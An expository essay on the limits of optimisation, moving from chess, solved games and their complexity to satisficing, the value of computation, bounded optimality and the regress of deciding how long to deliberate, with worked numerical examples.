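# The limits of optimisation in practical decisions with plural values

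## What it means for a decision to have a best answer

Optimising a decision means finding the best available option. Chess is a standard example. The rules fix which moves are legal, and with perfect play by both sides every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. A best move is any move that secures the best result the position allows, and it exists even if the player fails to find it.

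Choosing an occupation may differ from this task in kind as well as scale. No rules fix which occupations are open to a school-leaver, or how a life in each would turn out. The school-leaver also cares about several things, which may favour different jobs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, the philosopher John Tasioulas (2022) argues that even if teaching would suit someone better than surgery, it does not follow that any one profession is best for that person, all things considered.

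People can confuse decisions that have a best answer with decisions that don't. Someone who treats choosing an occupation like choosing a chess move may waste time searching for a best answer that does not exist. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a problem as a matter of taste when more work would have solved it.

### Rankings and scores

Suppose a person has four job offers and scores each from 0 to 10 on two things: its usefulness to others and the time it leaves for family.

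| Job | Usefulness to others | Time for family |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 6 | 7 |
| Surgeon | 9 | 3 |
| Researcher | 7 | 5 |
| Clerk | 5 | 6 |

The scores are a simplification. They depend on the assumptions that a person can put a number on usefulness and that nothing else about the jobs matters. Later sections cover objections to both assumptions.

An *option* is anything the decider could choose, here any of the four jobs. *Plural values* are things worth caring about that are not all amounts of one underlying thing. Usefulness and family time are plural values if an afternoon with one's children is worth having for its own sake, and not only because it produces some general good, such as pleasure, that useful work also produces.

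An *objective function* is a rule that gives every option one number, so that the best option is the one with the highest number. One such rule is to add the two scores. The totals are then 13 for Teacher, 12 for Surgeon, 12 for Researcher and 11 for Clerk, so Teacher is best. But the table does not require the decider to add the scores, and a different job could be best under another rule.

A ranking is *complete* if, for any two options, one is better or the two are equally good. The totals rank the jobs completely, with Surgeon and Researcher tied. A ranking is *transitive* if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C.

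A ranking of a finite list of options can be represented by an objective function exactly when it is complete and transitive. An objective function always yields such a ranking because numbers can always be put in order. A complete and transitive ranking can be turned into an objective function by scoring each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. Under the ranking by totals, Teacher scores 4, Surgeon and Researcher score 3 each, and Clerk scores 1. If A is at least as good as B, transitivity makes A at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's score cannot be lower than B's. If A is strictly better, A's score is higher, because it includes A itself and B's does not.

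Assuming an objective function means assuming that every pair of options can be ranked. The economist Herbert Simon made this point in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) about the economic theory of the time, which required a complete ordering of pay-offs and so could not treat apples and oranges as incomparable.

### Optimal and maximal options

An *optimal* option is at least as good as every other option. A *maximal* option is one that no other option is better than; it need not be at least as good as all the others. In *Reason and Justice*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (2016) argues that writers on ethics often overlook this difference and wrongly treat reasoning about a choice as unfinished until it produces an optimal option.

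When a transitive ranking is complete, the maximal and optimal options are the same, because an option that nothing beats must beat or tie with every other option. When the ranking has gaps, they can differ. Suppose the person with four offers declines to trade usefulness against family time, and calls one job better than another only if it is at least as good on both values and better on at least one. An option that loses such a comparison is a *dominated option*. Teacher dominates Clerk, scoring 6 to 5 on one value and 7 to 6 on the other. The other five pairs stay unranked, since each job in the pair leads on one value. Teacher, Surgeon and Researcher are therefore all maximal, and no job is optimal.

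With a finite list and a transitive ranking, there is always at least one maximal option. Suppose someone starts with any job on the list and keeps moving to a better one whenever there is one. Because the ranking is transitive, they never return to a job they have left, and because the list is finite, they eventually reach a job that no other job beats. No similar argument guarantees an optimal option if the ranking has gaps.

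In Sen's own example, terrorists threaten to destroy the historic city of Nineveh, without killing anyone, and to kill a thousand people somewhere else. Ashraf, who opposes them, can prevent only one of the two acts. Even after thinking as hard as anyone could, Ashraf may be unable to judge either rescue at least as good as the other. Ashraf can still rank many other pairs, and would give up Nineveh to save the whole of Syria. If both rescues are better than everything else Ashraf could do, both are maximal, and Ashraf has reason enough to carry out either.

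Sen calls this kind of gap *assertive*, because we have concluded that the options have no ranking. A gap is *tentative* if more facts or more thought would close it, but we have to decide before then. Sen reads the story of Buridan's ass as a case of a tentative gap. The ass starves between two haystacks because it cannot work out which is better. One of them probably was better, but the ass needed only a maximal option, and either haystack was plainly better than starving. On the more usual reading, the ass finds the haystacks equally good. Its death is then harder to understand, because both haystacks would be optimal and it could lose nothing by taking either.

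The lack of a common unit does not explain such gaps. Sen remarks that someone who loves bananas and hates apples has no trouble choosing between them, though the two share no unit. The trouble arises only when careful judgement neither ranks one option above the other nor finds them equal. Many philosophers call such options *incommensurable*, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh, revised 2025), but Sen uses the word for options that lack a common unit.

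The existence of assertive gaps is disputed. The same entry describes the view that all options are comparable and that people merely lack the knowledge to compare them. Sen replies that the logic of ranking does not require completeness, and that the convenience of a complete ranking for decision-makers is no evidence that one exists. This seems right, but it shows only that gaps are possible. The table of jobs does not settle the matter either, because some further consideration might rank Teacher and Surgeon even though dominance does not. Maximality can also be a weak guide. Here it rules out one job in four, and Sen accepts that reasoning alone cannot guide the choice among the remaining options.

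### Three reasons why a decider reaches no best answer

Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), lists what a decider must have under the classical model of rational choice: knowledge of all the alternatives, knowledge of their consequences or the ability to compute them, certainty about how the decider values those consequences now and will value them later, and one consistent measure of utility for comparing them. Real deciders fall short on every count. For practical purposes, these shortfalls can be sorted into three groups by what would cure them.

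A best answer may exist but take too much computation to find. Simon's 1955 paper includes a rough estimate that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. No player examines them all, but the rules still determine which moves are best. For some simpler games, researchers have proved by computation what the result of perfect play is.

In other decisions, nobody can list all the options or their outcomes. A job-seeker chooses among the jobs that come to mind, and each has decades of consequences that nobody can list in advance. Some tastes also form only with experience. In Simon's example, a creature does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some. Even when people are given a fixed list of options, they may look for others. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one alternative could bring either a very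 large profit or ruin, at odds that nobody could compute, and found that they tried to invent safer alternatives. Simon admitted that this was a casual trial, but the behaviour was sensible, and a computation over the original list could not have produced new alternatives.

A decision may have no best answer because the values at stake do not rank the options. Simon gives the example of a person who compares two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige, with no common measure for the four. That person could know everything about both jobs and still have no grounds for calling one better or the two equal.

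Suppose the decider had a computer with unlimited speed and memory. To find the best move in chess, a programmer would only need to enter the rules. To choose an occupation, the programmer would first need a list of options and outcomes and an objective function, which more speed cannot supply. More computing power therefore helps directly only where a best answer exists and the obstacle is the computation needed to find it. Elsewhere it can still help considerably, but indirectly. Software can suggest jobs that the decider had not thought of, forecast salaries, or remove the dominated options from a list of thousands, though adding jobs to the list does not make it complete. And if the programmer picks weights for usefulness and family time to settle the choice between Teacher and Surgeon, the ranking depends on those weights, which the computer only applies.

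These obstacles often occur together. In 1934–35 Simon studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department managed jointly. The heads of the two agencies appeared to agree on the programme's aims, but they quarrelled over how to divide the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. The textbook method in economics was to balance what a little more spending achieved on each side, but nobody could measure what either kind of spending produced. Faster calculation would not have ended the quarrel, because the two heads lacked these measurements and also had different ideas of what a playground was. One saw it as a green space in a crowded city, and the other as a place where children could play together with adult guidance.

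*Bounded rationality* is deciding well with limited time, information and computing power. For example, a chess player examines a few dozen promising lines and moves before the clock runs out. One form, *satisficing*, means taking an option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one. A person who wants at least 6 on both values takes the Teacher job and stops looking. If the standard is only 5 on both, someone who looks at Clerk first will accept it, although Teacher is better on both values. In his Nobel lecture, Simon describes a trade-off between finding the best option in a simplified world and finding a satisfactory one in a more realistic world, and says that neither approach is better in general.

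### Where the ideas come from

Simon's 1955 paper replaced the "economic man" of economic theory, who has clear knowledge, stable preferences and great skill in computation, with a decider of limited knowledge and ability. The phrase "bounded rationality" came two years later, in the book *Models of Man*, according to the introduction to a reprint of the paper by Competition Policy International. Plural values entered the discussion from political philosophy. Isaiah Berlin, in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, held that people face choices "between ends equally ultimate", and that to grade all values on one scale is to treat moral decision as a job for a slide rule. He relied on ordinary experience more than on proof. The claim that there are many values does not imply the relativist view that all value systems are equally true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value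 Pluralism* explains. Plural values do sometimes rank options, as they rank Teacher above Clerk. The distinction between maximal and optimal made it possible to state exactly what happens when they do not. Sen traces this distinction to a 1939 treatise by Bourbaki, the pen-name of a group of French mathematicians. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, applied it to decisions, arguing that people may have to choose even if they have not finished judging.

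### Questions for a decider

Someone facing a practical decision can take the questions in the following order. A clear answer to an early question may make some later ones unnecessary.

1. Does a best answer exist, as it does in a game with fixed rules, and can anyone compute it at a bearable cost?
2. If the computation costs too much, how long is it worth going on thinking?
3. Can the decider list the options and their outcomes, and if not, what should take the place of a full list?
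4. Do the values at stake rank the options, or would a gap remain even with all the facts in hand?
5. Is there good reason to combine the values into one score, and who should set the weights?
6. Without a combined score, how far can comparison narrow the field?
7. If several maximal options remain, how should the decider choose among them?
8. If an AI system makes the choice or advises on it, how does the system handle values that conflict?
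9. Does the measure leave out something that people care about, and does optimising it do harm?

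## Games with a best move that is too costly to compute

Chess belongs to a large class of games in which a best move certainly exists. The theorem that guarantees this goes back to a 1913 paper by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and it applies to games with five features:

- Play is finite, so every game ends after a limited number of moves.
- There are two players with opposed interests, so whatever one gains the other loses.
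- Nothing depends on chance, such as dice or shuffled cards.
- The players take turns, and both can see the whole position.
- The rules fix the result of every finished game.

In any such game, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. Chess has all five features. It is finite because a game ends in a draw once each player has made 75 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move, and a game can contain only a limited number of captures and pawn moves.

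### Working backwards from the end

A small game shows why the theorem holds. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of seven, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

The game is easiest to solve from the end. A player who faces one or two counters takes them all and wins. Three is a losing position, because the player must leave one or two for the opponent. With four or five, the player to move can leave three and win. Six is also a losing position, because either move leaves four or five. With seven, the first player should therefore take one and leave six. This method is called *backward induction*.

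The same reasoning works for any game with the five features. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and let V(p) be the value of position p for the player whose turn it is:

- If the game is over at p, V(p) is the result for that player.
- Otherwise, V(p) is the largest value of −V(q), where q ranges over the positions that one legal move can reach.

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and what is good for the opponent is bad for the player. In the counter game, V(0) = −1 because a player who faces an empty table has just lost. So V(1) = V(2) = 1, V(3) = −1, and so on up to V(7) = 1. Under this *minimax* rule, each player picks the move with the highest value, assuming the opponent will do the same. Because play is finite, the calculation always reaches finished games, so every position has exactly one value. A best move is any move that attains that value.

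The difficulty is the amount of work needed to find the best move. Seven counters allow 21 sequences of moves but only eight positions, so recording and reusing the value of each position saves effort. In larger games both numbers are huge. *A new metric for evaluating the performance and complexity of computer programs* (2025) cites an estimate of 10¹²³ possible games of chess, based on 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, counting each player's moves separately.

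### What pruning saves

A program can find the minimax value without examining every line of play. Suppose White has found a move that secures a draw and is considering a second move. If the first reply that White examines wins for Black, White can reject the second move without examining Black's other replies, because Black is free to choose the winning one. *Alpha-beta pruning* applies this reasoning throughout the search. The program tracks the minimum result each side can already guarantee and skips any line that one of the players would never allow.

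A program can sometimes establish the value of a position by examining a small fraction of the final positions in a full search. Suppose every position offers ten moves and the search looks eight moves ahead, four by each player. A full search examines 10⁸, or 100 million, final positions. To prove that the first player can secure a certain value, the program needs only one good move at each of that player's four turns, but all ten replies at each of the opponent's four turns, which gives 10⁴, or 10,000, final positions. Proving that the opponent can hold the first player to that value takes another 10,000. The two proofs share one final position, reached when both sides play their best moves, so the total is 19,999. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and reinforcement learning, describes the smallest possible search as the union of the two trees used in these proofs.

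This best case requires the program to examine the best move first at every turn, but it has to guess which move that is. Good guesses greatly reduce the computation needed for exact search, but even perfect guesses only halve the exponent. For the 10¹²³ games of chess, that still leaves about 10⁶² lines to examine.

### Grades of solution

A game is *solved* when its result under perfect play has been proved. Researchers distinguish three grades of solution by how much the proof provides beyond that result.

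| Grade | What it provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weak | The result from the starting position | Hex on large boards |
| Weak | The result, and a strategy that secures it from the start | Checkers |
| Strong | The value and a best move at every position that legal play can reach | Connect Four |

An ultra-weak solution may need no computation. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board, and the game cannot end in a draw. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if playing second. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win too, which is a contradiction. The first player must therefore have a winning strategy on a square board of any size, but this proof does not construct it.

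Strong solutions usually come from *retrograde analysis*, backward induction over a complete list of positions. Müller (2023) reports in *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* that John Romein and Henri Bal computed the value of all 889 billion reachable positions in the African game of awari in 2002.

### Checkers and Othello

In 2007 a team at the University of Alberta proved that checkers, or draughts on an 8×8 board, is a draw if both sides play perfectly. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) puts the number of positions at about 5 × 10²⁰. Working backwards from the end of the game, the team built a database of the results of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. One program chose the earlier positions whose values the proof needed, and other programs searched forward from each of them until the lines of play reached the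 database. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so pieces leave the board quickly and the searches soon reach positions with ten pieces.

Pruning avoided much of the search. The team had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves, and the forward search examined about 10¹⁴ positions, less than a millionth of the total. The project began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at its peak in 1992. It stopped in 1996 because the remaining problem was too hard, and restarted in 2001 on better machines. The eight-piece database, which had taken seven years to compute the first time, took a month in 2001.

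Othello is far larger, with about 10²⁸ positions. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, started from the 2,958,551 distinct positions with 50 empty squares. An existing program, Edax, spent ten seconds estimating the result of each, and longer on close cases. Takizawa then selected 2,587 positions whose predicted results, if correct, would make the game a draw. To check these predictions, Takizawa solved about 1.5 billion later positions with 36 empty squares, in a search that covered about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions. All 2,587 predictions were correct, so Othello is a draw with perfect play.

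Expert players already expected a draw in both games, with good reason. The computation proved them right and produced programs that never lose.

These programs may still fail to exploit an opponent's mistakes. A strategy that guarantees a draw remains a valid weak solution even if it misses a win after the opponent blunders, and both papers say that their solutions don't guarantee taking such wins. Takizawa (2026), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, defines a new grade between weak and strong. A *semi-strong* solution covers every position that can arise when one player, on either side, always makes a best move, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, and the other plays anything. It gives the exact value of each of these positions and a best move at each of the perfect player's turns. An engine with such a solution takes the best result available after every error, as long as it has played from the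 start of the game.

For Othello on a 6×6 board, the semi-strong solution required searching 43 billion positions, about 32 times as many as a weak solution. Takizawa also tried to list every reachable position, as a strong solution requires, but storage ran out after 4.5 trillion positions, when the list had reached boards with 25 of the 36 squares filled. In Connect Four, the semi-strong proof covers about 500 million positions, compared with 4.5 trillion for the strong solution. That comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the search used the existing strong solution to decide which moves to examine first.

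### Chess and Go in late 2026

Chess remains unsolved. Schaeffer's team estimated that it has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions, roughly the square of the number for checkers.

Exact knowledge of chess covers only the end of the game, when few of the original 32 pieces remain. Databases called *tablebases*, which researchers compute backwards from checkmate, give the result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings. *Op1*, a 2026 announcement from the free chess website Lichess, describes new tables for eight-piece positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. These tables take up 63 tebibytes and cover only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions, although about half of the eight-piece endings in real games are of this kind. Lichess says full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon".

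The difficulty of solving a game depends on its rules as well as the size of its board. Losing Chess uses the same board and pieces as chess, but captures are compulsory and each player tries to lose everything. Watkins's *Losing Chess* reports a complete proof that White wins by first moving the king's pawn one square. As in checkers, compulsory captures reduce the number of replies a proof has to cover.

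Go is further from a solution than chess. Players normally use a 19×19 board, and in 2023 Müller reported that the largest board solved was 5×6, with 6×6 in progress. The difficulty depends partly on the version of the rules. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (October 2026) uses a rule that forbids recreating any earlier board position. On the 5×5 board, Black can open in the centre and win by the full 25 points, which the computer confirmed in under 90 seconds for each White reply. On the 5×6 board, the paper proves that Black can win by at most 4 points, and checking just one of Black's first moves took more than an hour and 87 billion search steps.

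### What complexity theory proves about chess

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess on a board of n × n squares, with more pieces on larger boards and no limit on moves without a capture. They proved that deciding whether White can force a win from any given position in this game is *EXPTIME-complete*. This does not show that standard chess is intractable, although a common argument holds that chess is unsolvable because computer scientists have proved it so.

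EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in at most exponential time, meaning about 2 raised to some fixed power of the input size. A problem is complete for EXPTIME if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time, which grows only as a fixed power of the input size. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time method, so generalised chess, which is complete for the class, has none either. This is firmer than the usual evidence that a problem is hard, which often rests on the unproved assumption that P and NP are different classes.

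But the theorem is about how the work grows as the board grows. On the ordinary board, n is always 8. There are finitely many positions, so a program that looked up the right answer in a table would take a fixed amount of time. *A new metric for evaluating the performance and complexity of computer programs* points out that the number of possible chess games is a constant, however large. The theorem does not establish how large the constant is, or whether a shortcut would avoid most of the work.

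We can infer little from a game's complexity class about whether its starting position can be solved. J. M. Robson proved in 1984 that checkers on an n × n board is also EXPTIME-complete, but the Alberta team solved the 8×8 game 23 years later. Judging an arbitrary Hex position is also hard in general, but a short argument establishes who wins from the starting position on every board. The argument that chess is unsolvable in practice relies on the number of positions and the failure to find a shortcut. This is good evidence that chess will not be solved soon, but nobody has proved that no shortcut exists.

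### Strong play without a solution

Chess engines beat the best human players without computing whether the opening position is a win or a draw. They stop the search early and estimate the value of the positions reached. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this design to a 1950 paper by the mathematician Claude Shannon. Shannon proposed scoring a position by a weighted sum of features such as the balance of pieces, their mobility and the safety of the king. The minimax calculation then uses these scores in place of real results.

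Later programs learn their estimates from play. AlphaZero, a system from the AI company DeepMind, began with only the rules of the game. Its neural network estimates the likely result of a position and identifies promising moves, and a search uses both to choose moves as the program plays against itself. Training then adjusts the network to bring the moves it identifies closer to those the search chose, and its estimates closer to the results of the games. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger. According to *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (2025), AlphaZero reached superhuman strength without human knowledge of how to play.

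Chess engines outplay every human but still do not play perfectly. *What if chess would be solved?*, a light-hearted blog post on Lichess, repeats the developers' figure that the engine Stockfish 18 is 46 rating points stronger than its predecessor. With that gap, the newer version has an expected score of about 57% against the older one. If the older version had played perfectly from every position, no opponent could have outscored it over pairs of games with colours swapped.

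An estimate that is good enough for playing a game does not prove the game's outcome. Müller explains that a program can play well by concentrating on a few sensible moves for each side, but to solve the game it must consider every move for the losing side, however foolish. Much of the work on Othello went into positions where one player was already clearly ahead. Some researchers have therefore retrained AlphaZero-style networks to predict the size of a proof instead of the likely winner, so that the search can try smaller proofs first.

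A player who wants a good move in limited time can do without most of this work. Takizawa's 2,587 predictions from Edax were already correct before the search of 10¹⁸ positions, which added certainty.

### Equal moves, weak opponents and hidden cards

Even in a solved game, "the best move" can be misleading, because several moves are often equally good. If chess is a draw, every first move that preserves the draw is optimal. Ties are common in Connect Four when only wins, draws and losses count, so Takizawa's semi-strong solution needs a rule to break them in favour of columns near the centre. Which moves are best also depends on the players' aims. An Othello player who wants to win by as many discs as possible may have to play differently from one who only wants to win. In a tournament, the organisers decide which aim counts.

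Tied moves have exactly the same minimax value, unlike jobs that a decider cannot rank. The choice between them makes no difference against a perfect opponent, but it can matter a great deal against a fallible one. Suppose it is your turn in the counter game and six counters remain. Both moves lose against perfect play, so minimax rates them equally. But your opponent, you know, plays well only with three or fewer counters and otherwise takes one out of habit. If you take two and leave four, taking one is the correct reply and you lose. If you take one and leave five, the opponent takes one, you take one, and you win because the opponent faces three.

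To choose between the two moves, you have to predict how your opponent will play, and you cannot work that out from the rules of the game. A strong solution would not help, because it also assumes the best replies. Semi-strong and strong solutions let a player take full advantage of an error after it has happened, but they do not show how to make one more likely.

Zermelo's theorem also does not cover games with chance or hidden information. Chance is the smaller problem, because a player in a dice game can average over the possible rolls and still work backwards from the end. However, *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) points out that these averages rule out alpha-beta pruning, which makes such games harder to solve.

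When information is hidden, a game's solution may be a random strategy instead of a fixed move. In rock-paper-scissors, neither player sees the other's choice in time, and any fixed choice loses to an opponent who can predict it. The safe strategy is to pick at random, giving each option a one-third chance. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*. The safe strategy guarantees breaking even only on average over many games, and no single choice is best. It also fails to exploit predictable opponents. Against someone who always plays rock, it still only breaks even, while always playing paper would win every time.

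Poker needs the same kind of solution, because a player who bets only on strong hands reveals them. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues computed a near-equilibrium strategy for a two-player form of the game with fixed bet sizes. According to Müller, this form has about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points, and the computation took 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores. The team called the game "essentially solved", meaning that someone who played against the strategy for a lifetime could not distinguish it from a perfect one with statistical confidence.

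In two-player games with opposed interests, every equilibrium has the same value, so each player still has a best average result that they can guarantee. With three or more players, or interests that partly coincide, a player can do better in one equilibrium than in another. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road can both keep left or both keep right. Either is an equilibrium, and neither driver can tell from the rules alone which one the other expects.

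## Deciding how long to think

At some point a chess player has to stop thinking and move. Someone looking for a house or a job also has to decide when to stop looking. Taking longer may lead to a better choice, but it leaves less time for other things.

### Simon's model of satisficing

In his 1955 paper, Simon made the decider's task easier by simplifying the pay-offs. The decider sorts outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones instead of giving each its own value. Psychologists call the boundary the *aspiration level*. A satisficer takes the first option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. When several values matter, each has its own level, as it did for the job-seeker, so the decider needs no rate of exchange between them.

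Simon thought that chess players often choose moves this way in the middle and end of a game. White picks out future positions that are clearly won, finds a move that could lead to one of them, and examines Black's replies. If every reply still leads to a clearly won position, White plays the move. If some reply spoils the plan, White tries another move. When Simon tested the method on two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 of the roughly 10²⁴ legal variations. The saving depends on recognising won positions well before checkmate. In the opening there may be no such positions within reach, and Simon accepted that players may then need a finer scale for judging positions.

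Aspiration levels also change with experience. In Simon's model, people raise them when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower them when the search goes badly. A persistent person may look for more options before lowering the level. Either response makes the search more likely to end.

One objection is that a house-seller who counts any price above $15,000 as satisfactory would still rather have $25,000 than $16,000. Simon replied that the seller may never see both offers together. If offers arrive one at a time, the seller must accept or reject each before seeing the next, and so must decide how high to set the acceptance price. In an appendix, Simon showed how to calculate the best acceptance price, which on any day equals the average price the seller can expect by refusing that day's offers and acting optimally afterwards.

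Suppose a seller receives one offer a day for three days, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and has to accept the last. The third offer will be 0.5 on average, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above 0.5. Following this rule from the second day brings in 0.625 on average, so on the first day the seller should accept only offers above 0.625. This method, backward induction, is also used to solve games. It requires the seller to know the odds of every future offer, and Simon doubted that real sellers do. He expected them to start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust, and thought this good enough for many practical purposes.

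### When satisficing is the optimal policy

The best standard is even simpler if there is no last day and each inspection has a fixed cost. Suppose offers again fall evenly between 0 and 1, and inspecting each one costs 0.02 on the same scale. A searcher holding an offer worth z can expect the next one to be better with probability 1 − z. When it is better, the improvement averages (1 − z)/2. The expected gain from one more inspection is therefore (1 − z)²/2, and the searcher should stop once this is no more than the cost:

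(1 − z)²/2 = 0.02, so z = 0.8.

One offer in five is above 0.8, so the search takes five inspections on average. The offer that ends it is worth 0.9 on average, and the inspections cost 0.1, which leaves 0.8. Other standards do worse:

| Standard | Average inspections | Average offer accepted | Average cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (take the first) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
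| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.40 | 0.575 |

The standard stays at 0.8 however long the search has lasted, because the odds and cost of the next inspection never change and the searcher cannot recover what earlier inspections cost. Fixing the number of inspections in advance does worse, because the searcher pays for all of them even if the first offer is excellent. The best such plan is to inspect six offers and take the highest, which yields about 0.74.

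So satisficing is the optimal policy here once search costs are counted. But only one standard is optimal, and finding it requires knowledge that Simon thought most people lack. A searcher who held out for 0.8 would never stop if no offer exceeded 0.7. Simon's gradual adjustment of the standard prevents this, though it isn't optimal.

The case for satisficing is weaker when choosing a better option has no downside. The philosopher Michael Slote imagined a home-seller who could get a higher price with no extra delay or risk, but declines it because a lower price is satisfactory. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, objects that this seller is turning down free money, which could at least go to charity. The objection does not apply to someone who stops at 0.8 to avoid paying for more inspections.

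### The value of a computation

Thinking resembles this kind of search, since each further calculation uses resources and may improve the choice. The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1968 that a chess program should choose its calculations by weighing these two effects. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed the idea into a general theory and applied it to search in Othello. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition of the *value of computation*. It is the expected improvement in the final decision from performing a computation and continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. When no computation has a positive value, the decision-maker should stop and act.

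A computation is worth doing only if it could lead, alone or with later ones, to a different choice. Suppose a program compares two moves. The first wins half the time. The second wins either one-third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. The program can simulate a game after the second move, with a penalty equal to 0.005 of a win.

Suppose the first simulated game is a win. The second move's estimated chance of winning rises to 5/9, making it the better choice. One more simulation could not improve on that choice, because a win would confirm it and a loss would only return the estimate to one half, level with the first move. Two losses in a row, however, would lower the estimate to 4/9, and the program should then switch. The chance to make that switch is worth about 0.012 of a win. The simulations would take time worth about 0.007 of a win on average, since a second one is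 necessary only if the first is a loss. The program should therefore continue, although a rule based only on the next simulation would make it stop.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves that such a short-sighted rule never continues when the optimal policy would stop, but it often stops too early. The paper also shows that the total cost of computation under an optimal policy can exceed what the decision is worth. If wins and losses alternate in the example, the estimate keeps returning to one half, and another simulation is then as worthwhile as it was at the start, whatever the earlier ones cost. Very long runs are rare, because the average number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost per computation. In the example, learning which kind the second move is would be worth 1/12 of a win, so the average is at most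 17 simulations.

### Optimising the program or the mental strategy

Working out the value of each computation also takes computing, and can be harder than the original problem. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian therefore propose optimising the whole program instead of each decision. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program that can run on the same machine does better on average across the situations it will face. For example, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold an enormous but finite number of possible chess programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules. Nobody knows which one, but the machine can run it, whereas it cannot play perfectly within the time limit.

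"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" works out full solutions for simpler cases, such as a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and must choose a bin before the next letter arrives. Suppose the machine has three procedures: one takes 2 seconds and produces a decision worth 0.2, another takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the slowest takes 7 seconds for 0.7. With a known deadline of 8 seconds, the best program runs only the slowest procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 10 seconds, the slowest procedure finishes in time on only 30% of occasions, for an average value of 0.21. Running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one averages 0.25, because the machine usually has some answer ready. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the decision's value by a fixed amount, the best program runs the single procedure with the highest value after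 that reduction.

A designer who does not know how urgent the decisions will be can build a program that runs, one after another, procedures suited to deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. In one example, Russell and Subramanian show that this program, on a machine four times as fast, outperforms the best program built for the actual deadlines. If time has a steady cost instead, the program also needs a standard for when to stop, which they call an aspiration level. The designer must know the cost of time to set this level.

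*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) applies similar reasoning to human psychology. A researcher specifies a problem, the mental operations people could use on it and the resources each operation uses, then works out the best strategy and compares it with what people do. An apparent bias may turn out to be a sensible way to save effort. Lieder and Griffiths argue that such models can reconcile people's most impressive abilities with their apparent irrationality. Resource use is hard to measure separately, though. A researcher who adjusts the estimates until the model matches people's behaviour has shown only that the behaviour would be optimal if some set of estimates were correct. Predicting behaviour in a new task from the same estimates would be better evidence.

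| Approach | What it optimises | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Value of computation | The next computation, or the decision to stop | The options, the likely results of each computation, its cost and one scale of value |
| Bounded optimality | The program that makes the decisions | The machine, the range of situations and one utility function |
| Resource-rational analysis | The mental strategy for a type of problem | The available mental operations, their costs, the environment and one scale of value |

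### The regress objection

In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage described a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Standard decision theory requires the person to bet on the right digit, because that digit follows logically from what they already know. But computing it might cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could make room for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

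In *Why Bounded Rationality?*, Conlisk describes a regress that arises once thinking has a cost. Someone facing a decision, P, then has a second problem, F(P), which is how much effort to spend on P. Solving F(P) also takes effort, which creates a third problem, and so on without end. It is also odd to assume that someone who cannot find the best answer to P can find the best answer to F(P), which is often more complicated.

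In practice, everyone stops deliberating at some point. *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) identifies the puzzle as what would make stopping rational. The philosopher Jon Elster's answer was to satisfice at some level, by thinking no further and acting. Thorstad objects that this answer assumes what it should explain. A satisficer has to set an aspiration level and an order of search, and people often deliberate about both.

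*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman 1991) gives a mathematical reply. In one example, an agent can take $100 or choose a gamble that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent has all the information needed to work out which is better, but is uncertain until someone does the computation. Lipman expands the list of options to include every way of reducing this uncertainty, such as using a calculator. The agent may be uncertain about those options too, so Lipman adds the ways of investigating them, and repeats the process. He proves that the process eventually adds nothing new, although in general it must continue beyond any ordinary infinite sequence to reach that point. The agent then picks whatever seems best from the full list.

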